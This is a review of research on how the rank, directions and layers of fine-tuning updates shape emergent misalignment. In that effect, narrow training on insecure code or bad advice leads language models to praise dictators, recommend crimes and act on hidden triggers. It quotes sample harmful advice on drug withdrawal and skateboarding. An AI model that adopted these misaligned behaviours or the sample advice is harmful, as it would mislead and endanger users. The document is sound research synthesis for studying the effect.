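# How the geometry of a fine-tuning update affects the breadth of behaviour change

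## Fine-tuning updates, directions and how breadth is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a small set of examples, usually to teach it one task or one manner of answering. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the fine-tuning update, written ΔW, is the resulting change in the weights. Often the model's behaviour changes only on the subject of the examples, but sometimes a few thousand examples on one subject change its answers on almost every subject. The breadth of a behaviour change is the range of subjects it affects. Some researchers study how much of this breadth follows from the geometry of the update: its rank (the number of independent directions in which it can move the model's internal activity), which directions those are, and which layers of the network it changes.

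Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They took an aligned model, already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. They also ran a control in which the code is equally vulnerable but the user requests it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappears in this control, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Both datasets train the model to produce nearly the same tokens, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the broad misalignment.

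How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in about 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) attributes the 20% figure to OpenAI's GPT-4o and reports about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

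The educational control result is also less reliable on small models. Nadaf repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 14 billion parameters, and drew 400 answers from each fine-tuned model. The versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational versions gave 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original order. Most of the misaligned answers came from one question, so this is weak evidence of a true reversal, but it is a fair reason not to assume that the GPT-4o contrast holds for the open models used in most of the geometric work.

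### The residual stream and low-rank updates

These models are transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the vector has 5120 entries and passes through 48 layers. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that layer 20 contributes is still there at layer 40 unless something in between cancels it, and any later layer can respond to it. A direction in the stream is therefore a natural unit for describing what an update does.

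Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight matrix without restriction. The cheaper and more common method is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than both d and k. For an input x, A reduces x to r numbers, and B uses those numbers as weights in a sum of its r columns. The added output therefore always lies in the span of those columns. The constant α sets its scale. B starts at zero and A at random values, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight change a task needs has low rank, and found that a rank of one or two was enough on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288.

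In a rank-one adapter, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds b(a·x), up to the scale constant. The input determines only the number a·x, so the adapter can add or subtract different amounts of b but cannot add anything in another direction. A rank-one change can therefore be narrow if a·x stays near zero on unrelated prompts, and it has a good chance of being broad if a·x is sizeable everywhere.

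A low-rank adapter trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-14B, the last matrix in each feed-forward block has 5120 outputs and 13,824 inputs. Full fine-tuning of that matrix trains 5120 × 13,824 numbers, about 70.8 million. A rank-one adapter trains 5120 + 13,824 = 18,944, and a rank-32 adapter trains 606,208, under 1% of the full matrix. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues nonetheless induced broad misalignment with a single rank-one adapter.

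Three things complicate comparisons between ranks. First, "rank one" sometimes means one rank-one adapter on a single matrix and sometimes a rank-one adapter on every matrix. Nadaf's recipe adapts seven matrices in each of 48 layers, 336 in all, so it would write many directions even if each adapter had rank one. Second, scale often changes along with rank. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used α = 256 for a single rank-one adapter and α = 64 for rank-32 adapters throughout the model, which gives multipliers of 256 and 2 by the formula above. Some researchers use a rank-stabilised variant that divides by √r instead. Third, a low-rank weight update does not guarantee a simple change downstream, because the later layers are nonlinear and can turn one written direction into a shift along several.

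### Finding, adding and removing a direction

To find the direction that goes with a behaviour, researchers usually take a difference of means. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give a typical recipe. They ran a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice over a set of harmful answers and a set of sound answers to the same medical questions, recorded the residual stream at a given layer, averaged within each set and subtracted:

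v = μ(unsafe) − μ(aligned)

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector v̂. Researchers call such a direction a persona direction when it separates misaligned from aligned answers and adding or removing it changes behaviour.

The two sets of answers differ in wording as well as in harmfulness, and v can reflect both. Nadaf's method avoids this by having the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that frames the speaker as reckless and once after one that frames the speaker as cautious. Because the answer's wording is identical, the difference reflects only how the speaker was framed. Nadaf stacks many such differences and keeps the four strongest components, which gives a four-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction.

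The direction v can be used in three ways, of which measurement is the least invasive. The dot product h·v̂ measures how far an activation h lies along the direction, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a score of this kind at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Drake and Eberstadt measure the change made by fine-tuning. They subtract the original model's mean activations on a fixed set of texts from the fine-tuned model's, then take the cosine between this activation shift and the persona direction. A positive value means that fine-tuning moved the model towards the persona.

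Steering adds the direction while the model runs, so that h becomes h + λv. Mukherjee and colleagues did this at every token position with λ between 1 and 8. A negative λ pushes the other way. Projection removes the direction:

h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Projecting a subspace with orthonormal basis U out of an activation h gives h' = h − UUᵀh. Researchers can do this when the model answers, or on every forward pass during training so that the optimiser works with a model that lacks those directions at the chosen layers. They can also apply the projection to the gradient instead of the activations. These three methods give different results. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce misalignment, but not that a particular fine-tune works through that direction. Projection helps test whether it does, though later layers can reintroduce the direction after it is removed.

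Claims that two runs found the same direction rely on cosines, which have to be compared with a baseline for unrelated directions. The baseline for random directions can be calculated. If one unit vector is taken as the first coordinate axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of all 5120 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/5120, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√5120, or about 0.014. A cosine of 0.2 is about 14 times this baseline, but the baseline is too low for real activations. They are concentrated in a few of the 5120 dimensions, so unrelated directions extracted from them overlap more than random ones do. Nadaf's baseline for directions from separately trained models, measured on the data, is 0.11, about eight times the calculated figure.

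### The training sets

Four harmful datasets recur. The insecure-code set from Betley and colleagues pairs ordinary programming requests with code that has a security hole, such as an opening for SQL injection or an overly permissive file setting. No comment in the code mentions the flaw. A matching set pairs the same requests with safe code. The other three harmful sets, from Turner and colleagues, contain bad advice in plain prose on medicine, finance and extreme sports. In one medical example, a user who wants to stop taking methamphetamine asks how to prepare for withdrawal and is told that the symptoms are often mild and professional support is unnecessary. In a sports example, a beginner skateboarder is told to start with stair sets and that protective gear only gets in the way.

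Drake and Eberstadt call the code covert and the advice overt, since a reader can see the harm in the advice without a background in security. The examples also differ in length. Nadaf counts an average of 108 tokens in a code example and 44 in a financial one, so the same number of examples gives different amounts of training.

Such surface differences can produce an apparent finding. Rao and colleagues alternated risky and safe financial advice in training and saw the misaligned model recover within 40 safe examples, after which further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the model could be misaligned again. A comparison between two training sets is weak evidence until someone has checked for differences like this.

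### Scoring the answers

Under the rule that Betley and colleagues introduced, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the answer counts as misaligned if alignment is below 30 and coherence is at least 50. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) includes the coherence instructions. A score of 50 means that the answer "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused", and the judge is to ignore whether the answer is correct, so dangerous advice in fluent prose can score 100. Judges often give gibberish a low alignment score, so without the coherence minimum a broken model would look malicious.

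Some papers report misaligned answers as a share of all answers, others as a share of coherent answers only. Drake and Eberstadt reran the original recipe on the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and got 4.8% of all answers and 6.6% of coherent ones. For another of their models, the figures were 10.4% of all answers and 15.8% of coherent answers that weren't written in code. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) drops code, refusals and incoherent answers before computing anything. The gap can be much larger when an intervention damages the model. At one strong steering dose, Nadaf found that only 4.7% of answers were still coherent and that 87.4% of those were misaligned, which is about 4% of all answers.

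Measured breadth also depends on whether the evaluation counts answers that repeat the trained behaviour. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice might give more of it when a question from the general set asks for a quick way to make money. Nadaf removes such near-domain answers, which in one experiment lowered the misalignment rate from 33.7% to 22.6%. In a separate test, the same 700 answers were 45.4%, 50.4% or 58.3% misaligned, depending on whether near-domain answers counted and whether Nadaf averaged over questions or over answers.

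The judge's scores are also coarse. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, and 20 and 30 together made up more than four fifths of them for the main misaligned model. With the cut-off at 30, the misalignment rate was close to the share of answers scored 20. Changing the judge's instructions matters even more. Mukherjee and colleagues graded 547,156 answers under two sets of instructions. The judge rated 25.4% of the answers unsafe when told to check whether advice is potentially dangerous, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' own instructions, and 4.3% under those of Betley and colleagues.

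Low misalignment rates need particular caution. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning on two sets of non-malicious preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. After this fine-tuning, 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, respectively, met the usual definition of misalignment, about the same rate as insecure code produces in open models. A rate of 5% can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with a control that uses the same questions, judge and denominator.

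Partly for these reasons, Nadaf relies mainly on a measure that needs no judge at test time. It uses 195 pairs, each consisting of a misaligned and an aligned continuation of the same prompt. The margin is the log-probability the model assigns to the misaligned continuation minus the log-probability it assigns to the aligned one, averaged over all pairs. It rises as the model comes to favour the misaligned text. The margin detects shifts too small to show in sampled answers, but it can also change a lot without the model ever producing anything harmful.

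### Breadth at a given level of learning

Breadth, in the useful sense, is how much a model's behaviour changes on other subjects (out-of-domain) for a given amount of change on the subject of the training data (in-domain). None of these rates measures that on its own. If a change to the training recipe cuts misaligned answers on unrelated questions from 20% to 5%, the model may have learned to confine the behaviour to the training subject, or it may have learned less of the behaviour overall. Distinguishing the two requires both the in-domain and out-of-domain rates.

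Mukherjee and colleagues turn this into a formula, which they adapt from earlier work on image and text classifiers:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in and p_out are the two rates, and α is an intercept, unrelated to the α in LoRA. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates would otherwise bunch up. β is the generalisation slope. To estimate it, the researchers train many copies of a model, varying the learning rate and other settings, then plot each copy and fit a straight line. They add half a count to each rate's numerator and one to its denominator so that rates of exactly 0% or 100% can be plotted.

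To illustrate the slope's effect, we can assume an intercept of −1 and use two slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured for spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice. The slope was 0.63 when training changed only the three earliest layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three.

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate at slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate at slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | about 5% | about 9% |
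| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | about 36% | about 26% |

From the second row to the third, the model learns the same amount in-domain in both cases, but the out-of-domain rate rises by 20 points in one and 10 in the other. The first row shows that, with equal intercepts, the shallower line gives more spread when the in-domain rate is below 50%. A smaller slope therefore means a narrower change only once the model has learned the behaviour well, so a careful comparison also matches runs directly on their in-domain rates.

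The line closely fits the data it was fitted to, with an R² of 0.97 for medical to do-it-yourself advice when training updates every layer. It predicts less well for a model left out of the fit, where the typical error for unsafe advice is about 10 percentage points. Its main strength is that its slope changes little with the judge. Switching to the judging instructions of Betley and colleagues cut the highest in-domain rate from 98% to about 25%, but the slope for full-model training stayed between roughly 0.56 and 0.70 under all three judging set-ups tested.

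The slope and the older misalignment rate measure somewhat different kinds of spread. The out-of-domain prompts of Mukherjee and colleagues ask for other kinds of practical advice, such as cooking, home repair and computer security. Reckless medical advice is more similar to reckless wiring advice than insecure code is to praise of dictators, so a training method that limits the first kind of spread may not limit the second.

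## The view that narrow training pushes along a direction the model already has

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the original model already has a direction in its residual stream that represents a reckless or malicious speaker, and that its later layers respond to this direction on every subject. Such a speaker is more likely to give bad medical advice, so fine-tuning on bad medical advice can fit the examples by shifting the model's activations along the direction, which also changes its answers on other subjects. If this is right, a very small update should be enough to cause broad misalignment, and it should affect unrelated text much as it affects text on the training subject. Adding the same direction to the activations of a model that never saw the bad data should also cause misalignment.

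### A single rank-one adapter

Turner and colleagues showed that the update can be very small. Their rank-one adapter sits on a single weight matrix (according to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*), so everything it contributes is a multiple of one vector. The rest of the network keeps its original weights, so fine-tuning did not change how the layers after the adapter respond to that vector. Those layers must already have been able to turn it into misaligned answers on many subjects.

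This is a weak sense of "already has", because an arbitrary vector might push a network into harmful answers without playing any part in its normal operation. The explanation holds only if the original model already uses the direction, for example when it reads a villain's words, and results from a rank-one adapter cannot establish that.

Turner and colleagues also made the effect easier to study. Their models give coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier models, so the misaligned answers are unlikely to come from general damage to the model. They found the effect in three model families and in models as small as half a billion parameters, where earlier work had used 32 billion. Their 14-billion-parameter models give misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, though that figure is not specific to the rank-one adapter.

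Turner and colleagues describe a phase change during training, in which the model suddenly learns the directions that induce misalignment. We would expect a sudden change if behaviour shifts as soon as the adapter's vector lines up with something the later layers already respond to. But a direction built from scratch could also take effect suddenly, so the timing only mildly supports the view that the model already had the direction.

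### How one vector can affect every prompt

A rank-one adapter adds b(a·x), so the vector a determines how much of b is added for each prompt. To see why this matters for breadth, suppose the activation x has three entries. The first is 1 on every prompt, the second is 1 only on medical prompts, and the third is 1 only on programming prompts. A medical prompt then gives x = (1, 1, 0), a programming prompt gives (1, 0, 1), and a history question gives (1, 0, 0). The table lists a·x for three possible adapters.

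| a (invented numbers) | Medical prompt | Programming prompt | History question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a = (2, 0, 0), the adapter adds 2b on every prompt, so it is a constant steering vector, identical to adding λb with λ = 2. With a = (0, 2, 0), it adds 2b on medical prompts and nothing elsewhere, so the change stays narrow. With a = (1, 1, 0), it adds 2b on medical prompts and b on unrelated ones. All three adapters have the same effect on medical prompts, so they have the same loss on a medical training set, and that loss cannot determine which of them training produces.

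The gradient gives some reason to expect a broad one. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's output, the gradient with respect to a is (g·b)x. If adding more b would lower the loss on every training example, g·b is always negative, and each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of x to a. So a grows towards the average training activation, which in the example is (1, 1, 0). The more activations on different subjects have in common, the closer the result is to a constant shift. Real optimisers rescale these steps, and a starts from random values, so only measurements on trained models can show how constant the shift is.

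### Constant shifts in trained models

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, made such measurements on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They studied cases where a fine-tuned model applies something its training data only implied. In one task, they trained the model to pick the risky option in a series of choices never labelled "risky", then tested whether it described itself as risk-seeking.

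Their adapters had rank 64, so each could add vectors in 64 independent directions. The researchers recorded the vector that an adapter added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs. The cosine similarities almost always had absolute values close to 1, so the adapter was adding nearly the same direction on naval history as on its own task.

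The absolute value of a cosine ignores length and sign, so this result establishes a common direction without showing that the adapter adds a constant amount along it. To test whether a constant amount would work, Wang, Engels and colleagues averaged the adapter's outputs into one vector of fixed length and added it to the original model for every input. On a task where the model learns a numerical function under a codename, the fixed vector matched the adapter in early layers, though its results varied more and generalised less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on every task except one involving a hidden trigger. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) uses similar methods to recover fine-tuned behaviour with a single vector.

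These experiments support the constant-shift mechanism, with two limitations. None of the tasks tests emergent misalignment. The researchers also added the trained vectors at only some tokens, namely the last token before the answer in the risk task and the codename in the codename tasks.

The hidden-trigger task also shows that a constant shift can produce narrow behaviour. The model learns to choose the risky option only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A fixed vector, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, produced this behaviour with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what later attention layers pick up from earlier tokens, so it has an effect only when the trigger is among them. Their evidence for this explanation is preliminary.

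Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on misaligned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six misaligned models from Turner and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They found a clear shift that carried information about the training data, even though the web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. A narrow adapter of the (0, 2, 0) kind would have left almost no average difference on this text.

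That information is largely about the topic of the training data. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens most closely tied to the shift include "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers amplified the shift while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced fragments of investment promotion. The constant part of a misaligned model's update can therefore encode that topic as well as any general tendency to misbehave, so its presence alone does not show that the model has moved towards a malicious persona.

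Minder and colleagues regard the shift as a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this on three models trained to believe false facts, by resetting the activations along the shift to their original values. The loss on the training data rose in all three models, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two. Adding one sample of ordinary web text for every ten training samples was enough to weaken the shift considerably. Broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace of such a shift. The constant shift may therefore be typical of small, uniform training sets and much weaker in fine-tuning on varied data. The mixing experiments did not include misaligned models, so they do not establish that a weaker shift means less misalignment.

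### Persona features in the original model

The best evidence for the stronger claim, that the original model itself uses the direction, comes from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. They trained it on the GPT-4o base model's activations on pretraining documents and obtained about 2.1 million features. They did not use the misaligned models to fit these directions.

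The researchers then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or obviously wrong advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on questions that tend to elicit misalignment, steered the original model along each one, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent. The feature with the strongest overall effect, which they call the toxic persona, is most active in pretraining documents on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats it responds strongly to jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safeguards, especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. These examples show how the model ordinarily uses the feature, which a rank-one adapter cannot show.

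They also tested why fine-tuning would increase this feature's activity. With the original weights unchanged, steering along the toxic persona direction lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Moving along this direction therefore helps the model fit incorrect advice even before any fine-tuning. The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the misalignment score was still zero. This is consistent with fine-tuning gradually pushing the model along an existing direction, with the effect showing in its answers only once the push is large enough.

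The evidence favours several directions over a single one. Steering along the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers became slightly incoherent and gave misaligned answers even though the toxic persona feature stayed largely inactive. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues regard this as a different effect.

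GPT-4o's weights are not public, but *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Vetter and colleagues compared each misaligned model with a version trained on good advice from the same domain, which cancels much of the topic signal that Minder and colleagues found. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned. Effects were much weaker in the Llama and Qwen models.

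The control is demanding because the random features and those chosen for their meaning both came from the 200 features whose activity had risen most. In the three models tested this way, the random features produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, while the chosen features produced between 2.2% and 4.6%. However, only about a fifth of the chosen features induced misalignment.

The amount by which fine-tuning raised a feature's activity did not predict how well that feature induced misalignment. This fits the explanation poorly, because if fine-tuning worked mainly by pushing along the harmful directions, one might expect the features that rose most to be the most harmful. The finding is weaker evidence against the explanation if many of the largest rises reflect format and conversation structure, as the feature descriptions suggest.

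### Adding the direction to an untouched model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) steered an aligned model into misalignment with a difference-of-means direction, which does not require a sparse autoencoder. Such a direction comes from an already misaligned model, so fine-tuning might have created it. Nadaf avoids this problem by extracting a four-dimensional subspace from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using contrasts between a reckless and a cautious speaker.

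The subspaces from four domains, including code and sports, are similar. Their average overlap is 0.513, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 4/5120, or about 0.0008. Random subspaces are a weak baseline, because any contrast that uses similar wording in every domain will score well above them. Contrasts between writing styles overlap even more, at 0.801. But the part of the persona subspace that the domains share has an overlap of only 0.182 with the corresponding style subspace, so it is mostly something other than style.

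Adding the subspace to the original model produced misalignment that grew with the dose. At five doses, starting from zero, the misalignment rates were 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. The 45.4% figure is the lowest of the three described earlier, which come from counting the same answers in different ways. A random vector of the same size had no effect at any dose, though Nadaf tried only one. At the highest dose, the original model with the subspace added was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of the eight standard questions. This is strong evidence that the subspace can cause broad misalignment, but finding out how much of the fine-tuned model's misalignment comes from it requires removing the subspace.

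Nadaf also tested whether training pushes towards misalignment from the first step. He compared the first optimiser step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as material for a security course, and calculated how much each would raise the margin in favour of misaligned text. The step on the code without the course framing raised it more in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both, and a first step on ordinary chat data aligned more strongly with the margin than either. Most of the early movement is therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, and the apparent intent of the code adds a small push.

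All of Nadaf's results come from one preprint and one model. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so the subspace might have come from pretraining or from the later training that made the model an assistant. The later training is a serious possibility because the subspace has an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction associated with the assistant's character.

Drake and Eberstadt found evidence for this view in Qwen2.5-32B before instruction tuning. They took a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers and tested whether it also separates them in this base model's activations. It ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. They don't attribute the direction to human-written text, because modern pretraining data may include the output of aligned models.

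Steering the base model along this direction mostly made it incoherent. Drake and Eberstadt therefore moved the direction into a different model that had the same pretraining and could express the behaviour, a procedure they call a transplant. With directions from three training runs, an average of 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% with random directions. The average excludes a fourth run, which produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction. A direction from a separate run, tested on more answers, gave a rate of 3.55%, while a direction for sentiment gave 0.38%. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions.

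The transplant's rise of less than two percentage points is better compared with the effect of the fine-tune it imitates than with Nadaf's 45.4%. Low-rank training on insecure code gave 3.4% in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The transplant thus reproduces an effect of roughly the original size, although the recipient was not trained on any insecure code. The effect is still small, and the evidence comes from one model family in one preprint.

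### A specific direction or a drift back to the base model

Broad misalignment might instead occur because any further fine-tuning undoes some of the instruction tuning that makes a base model helpful and harmless. Drake and Eberstadt call this erosion, and distinguish it from amplification, which is movement towards a specific misaligned persona. Both would make a model's answers worse, so Drake and Eberstadt use geometry to tell them apart.

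The alignment axis is the difference between the activations of the instruction-tuned model and those of the base model. If a fine-tuned model's activation shift has a negative cosine with this axis, the model has moved back towards the base model. The second axis, the persona direction, is nearly perpendicular to the first, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04 to 0.06, so a model can move along one without moving along the other.

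Drake and Eberstadt then fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure or secure code, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. All four instruction-tuned versions moved back towards the base model by almost the same amount.

| Fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model | Cosine with the alignment axis | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 |
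| LoRA, secure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.05 to −0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.05 to −0.08 |

Only LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model towards the persona, and only that version became noticeably misaligned. Full fine-tuning on insecure code produced just as much erosion but almost no misalignment, so erosion alone is not enough to misalign a model.

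Erosion does not appear to be necessary either. LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code also made the base model give misaligned answers 1.8% of the time, although that model had no instruction tuning to erode. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the standard version when fine-tuned on bad advice.

Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona direction from the misaligned LoRA models, so the positive cosine for LoRA on insecure code partly results from how they defined the direction, which weakens the geometric part of the test. The values for the other three models are more trustworthy because Drake and Eberstadt did not use those models to define the direction. The squared cosines show that the persona direction accounts for about 1% of the squared length of the activation shift, while the alignment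 axis accounts for 56% to 64%. If the explanation is right, a minor component of the shift has most of the effect on broad misalignment.

One experiment by the same researchers seems to provide evidence against a pre-existing direction, but the evidence is weak. They added the persona direction to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout full fine-tuning on insecure code, and the finished model was no more broadly misaligned than one trained with a random direction. They conclude that movement along the direction cannot by itself produce the behaviour. But adding the direction during training also supplies the shift that the weights would otherwise have to learn, and other researchers use the same technique to prevent a model from acquiring a trait. A null result would therefore be expected even if the explanation were correct. The experiment also used only one training run,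 at a model size where even LoRA on insecure code causes little misalignment.

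## The view that the broad change is the easier one to learn

The three invented adapters in the previous section fitted the medical prompts equally well, though only one of them was narrow. Training could produce a broad change by using a direction that the original model already has, but it could also produce a narrow one. On one view, training rarely produces the narrow change because the broad one is easier to learn.

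Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* by producing both broad and narrow changes from the same data and comparing them. The broad change was easy to produce, but the narrow one took some work.

### Forcing a narrow solution

In the researchers' early results, a model given ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice answered about 60% of medical questions badly and gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. They also tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, so that a model that misbehaved everywhere would no longer fit the data, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions reached zero only when the researchers diluted the bad advice 1:12, and at that ratio the model gave bad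 medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers then penalised changes on other subjects directly. They had GPT-4o write a parallel to each medical example on another subject, such as finance, with both a correct and an incorrect answer. Training minimised the sum

L = L_med + λ·KL_other

L_med is the usual cross-entropy loss on the bad medical advice. KL_other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on the other subjects. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on how far the fine-tuned model's predictions move from the original's, not on whether the advice is good.

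With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a narrow solution exists, and its effect on medical questions can be at least as strong as the broad one's. The penalty might also work as a safeguard, but here its purpose is to produce a model for comparison.

A weak penalty can produce a model that only looks narrow. At lower values of λ, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuning update. The update already contained the broad direction, but too little of it to affect the answers. The comparisons below use models that stayed narrow under this test.

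The researchers made three narrow–broad pairs: two steering vectors, two rank-one adapters and two rank-32 adapters. All six are at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. Rank and layer are the same within each pair, so neither can explain the difference in breadth.

### Comparing the two solutions

To compare the solutions at equal size, Soligo and colleagues multiplied each trained update by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data. The narrow updates typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than the broad update's. The researchers describe the broad solution as more efficient, meaning that it achieves a lower training loss with a smaller change in the parameters. Efficiency plausibly matters because fine-tuning starts from an update of zero and follows the steepest local descent, which favours solutions that lower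 the loss a lot over a short distance.

Some of the difference in loss is unsurprising. The narrow model had to satisfy the penalty as well as fit the medical data, and an extra requirement usually makes the fit worse. At a minimum of the combined loss, the two gradients cancel:

∇L_med = −λ∇KL_other

Unless both sides are zero, removing the penalty could still lower the medical loss. The comparison therefore shows that the broad solution fits better than the narrow solutions the penalty produced, but a better narrow solution might exist.

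Removing the penalty and continuing to train is a more informative test, because the equation above implies that the model will probably start to move, but not where it will stop. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to broad misalignment, though they might have settled on a nearby narrow solution with a lower medical loss. In the reverse experiment, adding the penalty to an already broad model eventually made it narrow, which is less surprising because the penalty pushes directly against the broad behaviour.

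Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched over different learning schedules and also found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The one partial exception was training for many epochs on about four medical examples with a rank-one adapter, or 15 to 25 with a rank-32 adapter, which gave narrow misalignment without any penalty. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin, so they are poor evidence that a good narrow solution is easy to reach.

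Soligo and colleagues also tested how well each solution withstands noise. They replaced the trained parameters x with

x' = √(1−ε²)x + εy

where y is random and perpendicular to x. If y has the same length as x, the length of x' does not change. At ε = 0.6, for example, x' keeps 80% of x and adds 60% of the noise. At every noise level, and in all three pairs, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution. This test is not fully independent of the first one, because the noise is proportional to the length of x. If the narrow update is longer, it receives more noise in absolute terms.

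For a given parameter norm, the broad update also changes the model's predictions on pretraining data more than the narrow one does. In the early results, the broad models' predictions diverged from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow models' did, on both medical and general questions. Because the penalty applied only to non-medical subjects, the medical result suggests that the broad direction has an unusually large effect on the model's output wherever it acts.

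One interpretation is that pretraining gave the model a compact representation of misalignment because that representation helped it predict text. In the slides of a November 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues say they ran no pretraining experiments to test such hypotheses. They also say that their metrics lack strong theoretical grounding and that they have not validated them for prediction. The metrics describe a preference already known from the models' behaviour. A stronger test would measure them on a new dataset first, then use them to predict whether fine-tuning on it will change behaviour broadly.

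### Why a condition might cost more

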